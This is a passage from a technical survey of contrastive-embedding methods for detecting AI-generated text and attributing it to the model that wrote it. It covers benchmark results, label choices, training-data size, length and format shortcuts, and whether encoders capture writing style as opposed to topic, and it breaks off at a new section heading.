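A similarity of 0.62 to A does not mean a 62% chance that A wrote the text. The three similarities in the example add up to 1.32, and cosine similarities can be negative. Scores are calibrated probabilities only if, for example, about 62% of all texts that score 0.62 come from the named source. Contrastive training does not aim for this. It only orders distances, and the scale can change from one trained encoder to the next, as CLAID's thresholds show. Getting probabilities requires measuring how often the method is right at each score on further texts of known source, then converting the scores accordingly. The conversion is reliable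 only for texts similar to those.

The vote among a text's nearest neighbours depends on what is in the reference set, so three AI neighbours out of five do not mean a 60% probability that the text is AI-written. About 71% of the texts in MAGE's reference set are AI-written, so an unusual text with no close matches may get mostly AI neighbours because there are more of them.

Without a threshold, the centroid and neighbour rules are closed-set, meaning they always choose a listed source. Even if the similarities were only 0.11, 0.10 and 0.05, the nearest-centroid rule would still choose A. A threshold allows the answer "none of these", but it also rejects some texts by listed sources.

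### Adding to the reference set

A reference set can grow without any change to the encoder. Guo and colleagues call this training-free incremental adaptation. They run labeled texts from a new domain or model through the existing encoder and store the resulting embeddings and labels with the old ones. Later searches can then return the new entries as neighbours.

They tested this by leaving out one MAGE domain or model set at a time. They trained the encoder on the remaining data and built the original reference set from it. They then added the training texts from the omitted domain or model set to the reference set and tested on other texts.

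| Left out of training | Reference set | Recall on human texts | Recall on AI texts | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domain | Original | 68.22 | 96.99 | 82.60 |
| One domain | Expanded | 84.09 | 95.17 | 89.63 |
| One model set | Original | 93.90 | 90.48 | 92.19 |
| One model set | Expanded | 92.69 | 93.36 | 93.03 |

On new domains, the method's main error was mistaking human writing for AI writing. The expansion halved this error, from an average of about 32% of human texts to about 16%, but results varied widely between datasets. Before the expansion, the method recognised only 23.15% of the human texts in ROC, a collection of short stories, but 93.55% of those in CMV, a set of Reddit debates.

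Expanding the reference set helped less with new models because the method already handled them better. Guo and colleagues attribute the small gain to the encoder's existing ability to recognise similar models. Even so, with the original reference set, the method missed about a quarter of the texts by OpenAI's models and a fifth of those by the FLAN-T5 models.

Performance rose with more texts, and a small share of the available training texts already helped considerably on new domains. In the news domain XSum, however, 5% is still about 1,550 labeled texts.

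This experiment tested human-or-AI detection, so a text by a new model gets the right label wherever it falls among the AI texts. Attribution is harder, because the new model's texts must also lie apart from those of every other model. Guo and colleagues did not test whether they do.

### Adding a new source for attribution

La Cava and colleagues presented WhosAI as able to keep up with new generators once their texts are added. A year later, La Cava and Tagarelli wrote that OTBDetector, which uses the same centroid rule, needs retraining for each newly released model, and that this becomes less efficient as the number of models grows. The rule allows a new model's embeddings to be averaged into one more centroid, but training pushed apart only the sources on the original list, so the encoder may place the new model's texts among those of a known source.

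*On Continually Tracing Origins of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) directly tests this shortcut, using an encoder with no attribution training. The test used scientific abstracts by humans and six models, including Cohere's model and GPT-4, and added the models one at a time. After the last addition, accuracy was 61.97% with plain averages as centroids and 94.46% with corrected averages. On Chinese abstracts by six other models, the same correction raised accuracy from 54.83% to 86.03%.

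The correction deals with features that all sources share. The method first expands each embedding to 10,000 numbers with a fixed random projection, then computes

ĉ_k = (G + λI)⁻¹ s_k

where s_k is the sum of source k's expanded vectors, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. G, the Gram matrix, records how strongly each pair of features occurs together across all texts so far. A new text goes to the source with the largest dot product between its expanded vector and ĉ_k.

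For example, suppose source A has one text with the two-feature vector (10, 1) and source B has one with (10, −1). The first feature is the same for both, so it doesn't distinguish the sources, but it is large enough to give the two vectors a cosine similarity of 0.98. Here G is diagonal with entries 200 and 2, and ignoring λ, the corrected vectors are (0.05, 0.5) and (0.05, −0.5). A new text (9, 0.8) has cosine similarities of 1.00 and 0.98 to the original vectors, but scores of 0.85 and 0.05 with the corrected ones. Adding a source requires only updating G and storing one more sum, so the old texts can be discarded.

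*When New Generators Arrive* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of calculation with an encoder trained for attribution. Its method, RidgeFT, trains the encoder on the initial sources and then freezes it. For every source it stores a count, a sum and a feature matrix like G, and it solves for a new linear classifier whenever a source is added. It also shrinks the directions in which texts by the same source vary most, since these probably reflect topic or length, and it weights every source equally, however many texts it has.

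In the main test, the system started with five sources, counting humans as one, and then learned a sixth. Averaged over academic and social media texts and two encoders, its F1 score over all six sources was 0.886, against about 0.79 for plain averages and 0.849 for the best competing method. It recognised the new source less well than the original five, with scores of 0.804 and 0.902. The method needed little new data, and in one setting, cutting the new model's texts to 5% of the full amount left the overall score between 0.908 and 0.919. Neither this study nor the 2025 one compared its method with a growing nearest-neighbour reference set, so it is unclear how much of the advantage over plain averages would remain against that baseline.

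Sun and colleagues expect accuracy with a frozen encoder to decline as new models move further from the initial ones, because the old embeddings may lack the features that distinguish the new models. They suggest retraining the encoder from time to time. Ko and colleagues cite RidgeFT as a way to adapt without full retraining, but in October 2026 they still listed unseen model families as a problem for future work.

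## Source labels and training data

Every method so far needs texts of known source, first to train the encoder and then to compute the centroids or fill the reference set. Before collecting them, researchers have to decide what counts as one source. On TuringBench, changing that definition alone raised one method's F1 score from 0.78 to 0.99.

### Model, size or family

Many of TuringBench's 19 generators are versions of the same few models. They include five versions of GPT-2, three of GROVER (a model built to write news articles), two of XLNet, two of a translation model from Facebook's research group FAIR, and two of PPLM, a technique for steering GPT-2's output. Counting each of these groups as one source would reduce the collection from 20 sources, including humans, to 11.

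La Cava and colleagues trained WhosAI with all 20 source labels, and its F1 score never rose above 0.779. When they kept only one model size from each group, leaving 11 labels, the score rose to 0.99, whether they kept the largest sizes or the smallest.

| Method | Labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| WhosAI, all sizes | 20 | 0.761 to 0.779 |
| RoBERTa classifier, first on the TuringBench leaderboard | 20 | 0.811 |
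| DeTeCtive | 20 | 0.831 |
| WhosAI, largest size of each model | 11 | 0.990 |
| WhosAI, smallest size of each model | 11 | 0.989 |

The low scores come almost entirely from confusing versions of the same model. A method that always recognised the right group but guessed among its members would be right on one GPT-2 text in five and one GROVER text in three. Each group would contribute one label's worth of correct answers, so with 11 groups and 20 equally common labels, accuracy would be 11/20, or 55%. WhosAI's best accuracy was 78.9%, so it told some versions apart, and the centroids that La Cava and colleagues describe as identical must have differed slightly. Assuming near-perfect accuracy on the six sources that are alone in their group, WhosAI was right on about 70% of the texts from the other 14, compared with 36% for guessing within the group.

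WhosAI scored 0.990 on 11 labels, while RoBERTa scored 0.811 on 20. La Cava and colleagues compare these two scores and conclude that their method beats the whole leaderboard, but on the 20 labels WhosAI scored lower than both RoBERTa and a plain BERT classifier (0.800). Nobody has reported RoBERTa's score on the 11 labels, which might also be close to 1. *WhosAI*, La Cava and Tagarelli's short summary of the method for a 2025 database conference, repeats the comparison, and its results section does not mention that the higher score leaves out nine of the generators.

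Guo and colleagues tested DeTeCtive on all 20 labels. Its F1 score was 83.05%, two points above RoBERTa's, and its accuracy was 82.75%, one point above RoBERTa's 81.73%. This F1 score is well below 0.990 but better than WhosAI's on the full task. DeTeCtive and WhosAI use different encoders, losses and decision rules, so the reason for DeTeCtive's lead is unclear. Ai and colleagues' Contra-X reached a similar accuracy, 82.53%, on the same collection. The systems tested on all 20 labels thus had similar scores, whether or not they used a contrastive loss.

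Models with a common ancestor can sometimes be told apart accurately. Three of the seven generators in OpenTuringBench share an ancestor, because other companies built NeuralChat and SOLAR from the weights of an early Mistral model. Ko and colleagues ran OTBDetector on all seven, and it still attributed 99.76% of the test articles correctly. The versions of GPT-2 differ mainly in size, but NeuralChat and SOLAR were trained further on different data, which probably made their wording more distinctive.

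Family labels, like those in MAABench, avoid the problem of siblings and are enough for most purposes. Finer labels are useful when the exact version matters, for instance when checking whether someone is running an old model with a known flaw. A score means little without the number of labels and how many of them are siblings.

### One label for all human writers

The "human" label covers a much wider range of styles than any model's label. In OpenTuringBench it stands for 41,426 HuffPost articles by 11,615 journalists, and the triplet loss treats any two of them as positives, pulling their embeddings together. The articles have their publisher, period and editing in common, so the encoder may learn to recognise HuffPost articles instead of human writing in general.

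The human label in MAGE covers a broader range of texts, but unevenly. The training set has 95,596 human texts, of which a third are Yelp reviews and only 2,832 come from TLDR, a set of news summaries. The AI texts are spread much more evenly, with 20,000 to 26,000 in each of the ten domains. DeTeCtive has a high error rate on human texts from new domains, as one would expect if the human group mostly reflects the particular human texts in the collection.

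None of these methods gives each human author a separate label during training, so it is unknown whether that would help. Ko and colleagues leave human texts out of attribution and drop the human label from OpenTuringBench, so their scores on it cover seven sources, while those of La Cava and Tagarelli cover eight. Without a human label, a test can't show whether a system attributes a person's text to a model, which is the most harmful mistake it can make.

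### How much text the collections supply

Text found on the web rarely has a reliable label for the model that wrote it, so researchers generate their own texts by sending thousands of prompts to each model they want to identify. WhosAI and OTBDetector need one label per text, as does a classifier. DeTeCtive also needs the model series, which is easy to record but can be disputed, as with LLaMA and OPT in MAGE.

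| Collection | Training texts per AI source | Domains in training |
|---|---|---|
| TuringBench | about 5,600 | 1 |
| MAGE | about 8,800 on average | 10 |
| OpenTuringBench | about 33,000 | 1 |
| MAABench | 29,952 | 4 |

Other collections have fewer texts per source. M4, a detection collection that Guo and colleagues also used, has about 3,000 texts per model in each of up to five English domains. The training data for a 2025 detection contest at PAN, a yearly series of shared tasks on authorship, had between 262 and 1,374 texts for each of 22 AI sources, and 9,101 human texts.

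The number of domains and prompts matters as well as the number of texts, because training rewards any feature that separates the sources, even one that works only for a certain kind of text. La Cava and Tagarelli used only news, with up to 1,000 headlines from each of 42 subject categories, and gave every model the same kind of request. MAGE is more varied, with three kinds of prompt. An encoder trained on a model's answers to only one kind of request cannot learn which features of the model's writing are specific to that kind of request.

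### What more training text buys

To measure the effect of training set size, Ko and colleagues trained five methods on MAABench with 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 texts per family, and with the full set of about 30,000. DeTeCtive and OTBDetector use contrastive losses, while DA-MTL and Idiosyncrasies are classifiers trained with cross-entropy. All four used the same encoder, which Ko and colleagues derived from a seven-billion-parameter language model. Their own method, ATLAS, adapts a language model to each family and picks the family whose adapted model gives the text the highest probability, instead of comparing embeddings.

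The table gives accuracy in per cent with 1,000 texts per family and with the full set.

| Method | Same domains and versions | New domains | New versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive | 96.25 → 99.49 | 83.87 → 95.38 | 60.10 → 70.08 | 56.95 → 62.92 |
| OTBDetector | 48.64 → 99.42 | 35.61 → 95.44 | 31.67 → 71.27 | 33.39 → 65.02 |
| DA-MTL | 95.91 → 99.45 | 84.08 → 94.59 | 59.82 → 72.78 | 55.96 → 66.15 |
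| Idiosyncrasies | 95.44 → 99.52 | 81.98 → 94.39 | 60.04 → 71.02 | 56.74 → 65.66 |
| ATLAS | 98.65 → 99.77 | 96.36 → 98.11 | 80.10 → 84.36 | 67.20 → 74.30 |

Some of these full-set figures differ by up to 1.7 points from the three-run averages that Ko and colleagues report for the same methods, so gaps of a point or two between methods mean little.

With 1,000 texts per family, four of the five methods attributed at least 95% of texts correctly under training conditions, while OTBDetector attributed less than half. It needed 10,000 texts to reach 98.29%, and with that many or more it performed about as well as the others.

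The likely cause is its triplet loss. Ko and colleagues used a version that compares each anchor with only the farthest positive and the nearest negative in the batch, while DeTeCtive's loss uses every text in the batch and adds a classifier's cross-entropy. They also set the margin to 1.0 from the start, whereas WhosAI's margin starts at 0.1 and grows.

Training time also plays a part. With 1,000 texts from each of five families, batches of 120 and five passes through the data, OTBDetector's encoder gets only about 200 weight updates, compared with about 6,200 on the full set and 30,000 in the original WhosAI experiments. More passes through the small set might have closed some of the gap. The experiment therefore shows that this triplet-loss setup is a poor choice for small collections, but it does not show that contrastive methods in general need a lot of data. DeTeCtive, which is also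 contrastive, needed no more data than the two classifiers.

Ko and colleagues conclude that additional data improves robustness more than accuracy under training conditions. This holds in percentage points, since ATLAS gained 1.12 points under training conditions and 7.10 when both domain and version were new. But the relative reduction in errors can be larger under training conditions. With thirty times as much text, DeTeCtive's error rate fell about sevenfold under training conditions, from 3.75% to 0.51%, but only by a quarter on new versions, from 39.9% to 29.9%.

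Results on new domains fall in between. DeTeCtive reached 94.08% accuracy on them with 5,000 texts per family, and with more texts its accuracy fluctuated between 93% and 95%. The extra texts all came from the same four domains and a single version of each family, so they added little variety. Ko and colleagues did not test varying the number of domains or versions while keeping the number of texts fixed, which would be more informative for planning data collection.

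### Length and format as shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that identifies a text's source in one collection only because of how the researchers built that collection. Text length is the simplest example. In TuringBench, the generators' average article length ranged from 101 words for the newer FAIR model to 416 for the large XLNet. The generators also punctuated differently. The next table lists the 11 sources from WhosAI's high-scoring run in order of text length. Sentence length is the average number of words divided by the average number of sentences.

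| Source | Average words | Words per sentence | WhosAI's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR (2020) | 100.6 | 20 | 0.984 |
| GPT-2, largest | 117.8 | 29 | 0.960 |
| GPT-3 | 129.5 | 26 | 0.968 |
| PPLM with GPT-2 | 188.9 | 16 | 0.991 |
| Transformer-XL | 211.7 | 22 | 0.995 |
| Human | 232.7 | 16 | 0.995 |
| GROVER, largest | 278.9 | 30 | 0.998 |
| GPT-1 | 316.7 | 30 | 1.000 |
| XLM | 387.8 | 92 | 1.000 |
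| CTRL | 398.1 | 20 | 0.999 |
| XLNet, larger | 415.8 | 97 | 1.000 |

WhosAI scored 1.000 on both XLM and the larger XLNet, but these models rarely ended a sentence, which makes their texts easy for anyone to recognise. The scores are therefore weak evidence that WhosAI can recognise modern models, which end their sentences properly.

The four shortest sources also have the four lowest scores. This may be because short texts contain less evidence, or because three of these sources have nearly the same length, so length can't help to separate them. GPT-2 and GPT-3 also come from the same developer, which may make them harder to tell apart. The averages aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. A classifier given only the word count would measure how well length alone identifies the source, but La Cava and colleagues did not try one.

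An encoder's output can reflect a text's length even though it always has the same number of entries. BERT adds a vector for each token's position to that token's starting vector, so the average of the token vectors in a 400-word text includes traces of late positions that a 100-word text doesn't have. Length might explain some of WhosAI's success at separating versions of one model. Texts from the two XLNet versions averaged 226 and 416 words, and those from the two FAIR versions averaged 221 and 101, but the averages for four of the five GPT-2 versions were within about three words of each other.

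OpenTuringBench has milder differences of the same kind. La Cava and Tagarelli found that its AI articles tended to be shorter than its human ones and scored as harder to read on standard formulas based on word and sentence length.

Ko and colleagues tried to remove such clues from MAABench when they generated the texts. Besides the target of 90 to 220 words, the shared prompts included these instructions:

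- leave out titles, headings, bylines, lists and markdown, the symbols that chatbots use for formatting;
- begin directly with the content and add no closing remark;
- invent all names, dates and figures, leaving no blanks;
- do not refuse or add a warning.

Without controls, a refusal, a bulleted list or an opening such as "Sure, here is your article" would have immediately identified some model families. Ko and colleagues discarded texts clearly outside the length range, allowed up to three attempts per item and selected human texts of the same length.

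These measures reduced the length differences without removing them. Mistral's texts average 161.8 words and Claude's 198.8. About 95% of Claude's texts have at least 180 words, while half of Mistral's have 161 or fewer. Attributing every text of 180 words or more to Claude and every shorter one to Mistral would therefore be right for at least 72% of an equal mixture of the two. Length is much less informative across all five families, since GPT, Claude and Gemini all average between 192 and 199 words. Length alone can't produce an accuracy above 99%, but it may contribute to it.

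The controls also limit what the scores apply to, because real chatbot answers often have headings, lists and polite openings, which MAABench's training data lacks.

### Training on unlabelled text

Labels for a new model are scarce in its first weeks, but unlabelled text is often plentiful. In 2023, Bhattacharjee, Kumarage and colleagues (2023), in *ConDA*, used such text to adapt a detector. They assumed that they had labelled human and AI texts for one generator and a mixed, unlabelled set of human and AI texts for another. The loss has three parts:

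L = (1 − λ₁)/2 × (CE + CE′) + λ₁/2 × (C_old + C_new) + λ₂ × MMD

CE is the cross-entropy of a human-or-AI classifier on the labelled texts, and CE′ is the same for copies in which a program has replaced some words with synonyms. C_old and C_new are contrastive losses on the labelled and the unlabelled set. These losses need no labels, because the positive for each text is its own altered copy and the negatives are all the other texts in the batch. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart the two sets are by mapping their embeddings into a higher-dimensional space, averaging each set there and taking the distance between the averages. Minimising it makes the two sets overlap, so that a boundary between human and AI text learned on the labelled set also works on the unlabelled one. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the terms.

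Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested all 30 ordered pairs of six TuringBench generators, using labelled texts from one generator and unlabelled texts from the other. For each unlabelled generator, the table gives the F1 score averaged over the five possible labelled generators, alongside the score of a classifier trained only on the labelled texts.

| Unlabelled generator | Labelled texts only | ConDA |
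|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 57.2 | 84.6 |
| FAIR (2019) | 41.2 | 54.8 |
| GPT-2, largest | 74.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-3 | 64.8 | 83.2 |
| GROVER, largest | 37.6 | 73.4 |
| XLM | 81.0 | 90.2 |

ConDA improved scores on 25 of the 30 pairs and lowered them on three. Removing any of the three parts of the loss lowered the scores, but removing the contrastive losses lowered the GPT-2 average only from 86.6 to 85.4.

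ConDA's results depended heavily on which generator supplied the labelled texts. With GROVER as the labelled generator, it scored 99 on CTRL and XLM but 27 on FAIR. With GPT-3, it scored between 63 and 69 on every target, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the GPT-3 texts in TuringBench are noisy. On a new set of ChatGPT news articles, its AUROC ranged from 0.626 to 0.877 across labelled generators, averaging 0.733. DetectGPT, an existing method that needs no labelled texts, reached 0.774. Without labels for the new model, a user can't check which old generator works best, so the average is a better guide than the maximum.

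ConDA only detects AI text, and its central idea doesn't carry over to attribution because the MMD term removes the differences between generators that attribution depends on. An attribution method could still use the two contrastive losses on unlabelled text, but it would need another way to find the new model's texts in the mixture.

### Altered and rewritten texts

Researchers can also enlarge a labelled collection by adding altered copies of its texts, which is called data augmentation. Small random changes have not helped attribution so far, and deleting tokens from WhosAI's training texts barely changed its F1 score. In detection, the F1 score stayed near 1, but the deletions left human and AI texts closer together in the embedding space. Their average cosine similarity rose from 0.050 to more than 0.27 in the runs with the largest sizes.

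Synonym replacement worked best among the changes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried, but it is particularly risky for attribution. Treating a text and its reworded copy as a positive pair trains the encoder to ignore exact word choice, which may be almost the only difference between two models' writing.

A stronger kind of augmentation uses a language model to rewrite human texts. For the PAN 2025 contest, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Authorship Verification Based on Contrastive-Enhanced Dual-Model Decision System*, told GPT-4.1 to rephrase 1,000 human passages while keeping their meaning and writing style. They labelled the rewrites as AI texts and put each in the same batch as its original. Because the two have the same content but opposite labels, the encoder can't separate them by topic and has to use the wording. The training objective was 90% supervised contrastive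 loss and 10% cross-entropy.

Liu and colleagues did not train a version without the rewritten texts, so it is unclear how much the rewriting contributed. On the contest's validation texts, the mean of five scores was 0.997 with cross-entropy alone and 0.998 with the contrastive loss added, both too close to the maximum of 1 to show an effect. On the hidden test set, they report a mean of 0.871 and third place among 24 teams in the abstract, but 0.928 and seventh place in the results section. According to the results section, the system wrongly flagged 0.5% of human texts and missed 12% of AI texts.

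Attribution datasets can include the same kind of pairing from the start. MAABench contains a text by every family for each prompt, so a batch can include five texts on one subject with five different labels. A random batch rarely does, because it contains only 128 of the roughly 150,000 training texts. Grouping texts by prompt would give the encoder many more negatives that match the anchor in subject, without generating more text. Ko and colleagues did not test this for the contrastive methods, and they balanced OTBDetector's batches only by family.

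## Writing style as opposed to topic, prompt and format

Training on source labels rewards shortcuts such as length and layout as readily as writing style. The case for embedding-based attribution assumes that the encoder relies on writing style. The argument has four premises:

1. Each language model has habits of wording that persist across topics and prompts.
2. These habits differ more between models than within one model.
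3. Contrastive training on source labels captures the habits, and not topic, prompt or format.
4. The habits carry over to new texts and new models.

The last premise needs tests on unfamiliar domains and versions. Experiments with known models can test the others.

### A working definition and a hard case

Researchers who measure style automatically usually define it as the features that a writer's texts share across topics and that other writers' texts on the same topics lack. Frequent semicolons are part of a writer's style if they appear in both match reports and recipes, whereas the word "goalkeeper" reflects the topic. Format is a borderline case. A model may habitually add headings to everything, but a user can suppress them with one instruction, so researchers usually treat format as a shortcut rather than as part of style.

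Suppose models A and B both answer a question about football, and A also answers one about baking. Attribution requires A's two answers to lie closer together than the two football answers. A general-purpose embedding tends to place the football answers closer together because it arranges texts by meaning.

For example, suppose the first number in each embedding represents football content, the second baking content and the third the model's habits. Model A's football answer is (3, 0, 1), model B's is (3, 0, −1), and A's baking answer is (0, 3, 1). The cosine similarity of the two football answers is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, while that of A's two answers is 1/10 = 0.1. The embeddings do contain some information about the model, but the topic affects their similarity much more.

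Subtracting the average embedding of all the answers to the same question removes the topic. Suppose model A's answers have the embeddings (3, 0, 1) for football and (0, 3, 1) for baking, and model B's have (3, 0, −1) and (0, 3, −1). The averages are (3, 0, 0) for football and (0, 3, 0) for baking. After the subtraction, both of A's answers become (0, 0, 1) and both of B's become (0, 0, −1).

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) did this with real texts. Eight models from different families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered 799 open-ended prompts. A linear classifier identified the model from a general-purpose OpenAI embedding of each answer, with 66.0% accuracy on the original embeddings and 83.8% after the subtraction, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The subtraction is only a diagnostic, because it requires answers from all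 the candidate models to the same prompt. An attribution encoder has to suppress the topic without those answers.

Other evidence suggests that general-purpose embeddings fail the hard case. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers by 25 models to open-ended questions, with 50 answers per model. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models on average, and answers by different models were sometimes more alike than answers by the same model. The paper concludes that models converge on the same ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this, because 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt also passed the first paper's threshold for convergence. Much of the similarity therefore came from answering the same prompt. On either interpretation, these embeddings put the two football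 answers close together.

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) is a benchmark of 96 datasets for style embeddings. In one task, which resembles the hard case, an encoder must match texts by style while a distractor text shares the topic but not the style. Two encoders trained to capture meaning, all-mpnet-base-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, scored 14.6% and 23.1% accuracy. The best style encoder, StyleDistance, scored 44.0%, so suppressing topic is difficult even for encoders built to do it.

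### Habits that persist and habits that vary

How often a model uses contractions such as "don't" is a simple example of its writing habits. Rudnicka (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, gave six current models the same prompts on societal topics that an earlier study had given to six models in 2024. The current models used between just over 1,200 and more than 30,000 contractions per million words. At those rates, one model would average about six contractions in a 200-word text, and another would use about one in every four such texts. Each model also had its own profile on other measures, although the 2026 models as a group differed from the 2024 group.

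Modarres and colleagues measured how much of this remains without the obvious clues. They trained separate classifiers on layout features (such as length, headings and punctuation), on short sequences of words and characters, and on all features together. They then stripped the texts of their opening and closing words, formatting, capital letters and punctuation, had a language model paraphrase them, or did both. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the eight models.

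| Version of the text | Layout features | Word and character sequences | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Stripped | 25.6 | 67.8 | 67.0 |
| Paraphrased | 48.1 | 68.2 | 71.9 |
| Paraphrased and stripped | 23.1 | 53.9 | 55.9 |

Layout features lose most of their value when the layout is removed, but word choice still identifies the model two-thirds of the time. Even after another model paraphrases the text, the combined features identify the source more than four times as often as guessing would. This is good evidence that models have persistent habits of wording. The experiment did not use contrastive training, so the evidence does not depend on it.

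The habits also carried over between sets of prompts. A classifier trained on three prompt sets and tested on the remaining one averaged 75.5% accuracy, about six points lower than when all the sets were mixed. The type of task mattered much more. On one of the held-out sets, accuracy was 84.7% for explanations, 87.8% for creative writing and 95.3% for arguments and advice, but only 35.9% for rewriting a given text and 39.4% for combining several sources into one. Modarres and colleagues explain that such tasks fix much of the content and structure, which leaves a model less room for its own wording.

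The claim that models differ more from each other than from themselves holds well across families but poorly within some of them. The classifier chose correctly between two Llama models 61.4% to 72.1% of the time, depending on the pair, against 50% for guessing. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 were the hardest to tell apart. However, shared ancestry does not always make models hard to distinguish, since the classifier separated a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model from a smaller model distilled from it 99.6% of the time.

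A system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a user's request, can also change a single model's style considerably. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo under two system prompts. With the original ChatGPT system prompt, the model's style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under a minimal system prompt. The study also found that most models converge on a few shared styles. Rudnicka's comparison and that of Modarres and colleagues gave all the models the same prompts, which favours the premise. An investigator rarely knows the system prompt behind an unknown text, and a reference set gathered under a different one may represent the model badly.

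### Encoders trained on human authors

Researchers first had to separate style from topic in human writing. People return to the same subjects, so topic alone can reveal an author. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) measured this with 34 recent papers on computational linguistics. Claude Opus 5.5 named one of a paper's authors 12% of the time from five topic keywords, 53% of the time from the title and abstract, and 76% of the time from the full text. So an encoder trained on a scientist's papers could score well by learning the scientist's field.

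A style representation is an embedding from an encoder that researchers have trained to recognise authors whatever they write about. The training is contrastive, and the choice of pairs determines how much topic can help:

- LUAR takes as positives two samples that the same person wrote on the discussion site Reddit at different times, over a history of months or years. Negatives are samples by different people. The hope is that a person's topics change over time while the style stays the same.
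- CISR also controls the topic directly. Its positives are texts by one person in different Reddit forums, and its negatives are texts by different people in the same forum.
- StyleDistance uses artificial examples that vary style and topic separately.

CISR's training penalizes an encoder that relies on topic, because such an encoder would place the positives far apart and the negatives close together. Topic still helps LUAR whenever a person keeps writing about the same interests.

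The STEB results show the effect of this difference. In one task, an encoder must decide whether two passages have the same author. The table gives the AUROC for this task as a percentage, first on pairs where topic helps and then on pairs where it does not, and the accuracy on the distractor task.

| Encoder | Topic helps | Topic does not help | Distractor task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR (best version) | 86.6 | 61.2 | 19.8 |
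| CISR | 79.4 | 65.6 | 33.8 |
| StyleDistance | 75.5 | 62.2 | 44.0 |

LUAR loses 25 points when topic is no longer a useful cue, and CISR loses 14. StyleDistance was trained on some of the distractor data, and Rivera Soto and colleagues found that its lead over CISR on content independence shrinks to about two points when those datasets are excluded.

When every language model answers the same prompts, topic cannot reveal which model wrote a text. But it can still make the embeddings of one model's texts vary so much that they overlap with another model's.

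### Recognising language models from a few examples

An encoder trained only on text by human authors can still tell language models apart. To distinguish millions of people, it has to respond to many features of style, such as punctuation, sentence structure and function words. Language models differ in these features too, so the encoder can treat each model as another author. Machine text also tends to vary less in style than human writing, which makes each model easier to recognise.

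In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations* (2024), Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues tested this on the models of the time, including ChatGPT and Llama 2. They trained LUAR on Reddit comments by about five million people. The test texts were at most 128 tokens long and came from five other domains: product reviews, scientific abstracts, peer reviews, how-to guides and Wikipedia. For the product reviews, they prompted the model to imitate the writer of a real review, so that its style would vary as much as possible.

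In each trial, they computed a single embedding for a small reference group of texts by one model. They then embedded other groups of the same size, each by the same model or by a human, and scored each group by the cosine similarity of its embedding to the reference embedding. They measured performance by AUROC, restricted to thresholds at which at most 1% of human groups are wrongly attributed to the model and rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5.

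| Encoder | Training | Five texts per group | Ten texts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | Reddit authors | 0.868 | 0.958 |
| LUAR, trained further | Political posts by people, GPT-2 and OPT | 0.877 | 0.940 |
| CISR | Reddit authors, topic controlled | 0.839 | 0.933 |
| SBERT | Similarity of meaning | 0.621 | 0.716 |

Both style encoders did far better than SBERT, and further training on older AI models made little difference. A few short texts were thus enough to recognise a model the encoder had never seen, but LUAR scored only about 0.60 on single texts in a later test. The method therefore suits an investigator who has several texts and good reason to think they share a source.

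A side experiment with another few-shot method tested which shortcuts mattered. Restricting its training texts to one topic barely changed the score (0.765 to 0.769), but also cutting them to a similar length raised it to 0.844.

These results support the premise that models have persistent habits, including when the prompt asks for a different style. They are much weaker evidence of differences between models, because every wrong candidate in the test was human. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues report that their method can also predict which model wrote a text, but the paper's evidence is a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, in which the models separate better with LUAR than with SBERT. Their test with several target models counted a text as correct if it resembled any model's reference group, even the wrong one.

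### Style as what a paraphrase changes

Author labels are a workaround, since they indicate style only if the pairs rule out topic. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, define style without reference to authors, as the features that a paraphrase changes. Their training method, LUSR, uses a million Reddit posts and works as follows:

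1. A language model (Mistral 7B) paraphrases a human post.
2. An SBERT encoder, whose weights stay fixed, turns the original post into a vector that represents its meaning.
3. A trainable style encoder turns the original post into a second vector.
4. A small Llama model receives the paraphrase and both vectors, and training rewards it for reproducing the original post word for word.

The paraphrase and the SBERT vector already supply the meaning, so the style vector can reduce the error most by carrying what the paraphrase lost, such as punctuation, sentence structure and word choice. Keeping SBERT fixed is important, because otherwise the two encoders could divide the information between them in any way. When Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews also trained SBERT, the detection score with five reference texts fell from 0.96 to 0.91.

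On a version of the 2024 detection test, LUSR scored 0.69 with one reference text and 0.96 with five, compared with 0.61 and 0.89 for the best versions of LUAR. LUSR was also competitive at recognising human authors, although it never used author labels. Its average AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.78 for LUAR and 0.70 for CISR. A training objective that targets only wording can therefore produce an encoder that works for both people and language models, which is further evidence that the writing habits are real.

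The results also show that the encoder did not fully separate style from content. In one test, each anchor sentence comes with two candidates, one in the same style with different content and the other a paraphrase in a different style. LUSR chose the same-style candidate 25% of the time, CISR 24%, StyleDistance 30% and LUAR 5%. Random guessing would score 50%, so content usually outweighed style for all four encoders.

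The definition has two weaknesses for attribution. Paraphrasing can also change length and layout, so the definition may count these as style. Because every training pair contrasts human wording with machine wording, the encoder learns mainly what distinguishes the two. It is unknown whether this includes the finer differences between two language models, since all of LUSR's detection scores measure how well it separates AI text from human text.

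### Training for invariance to the prompt

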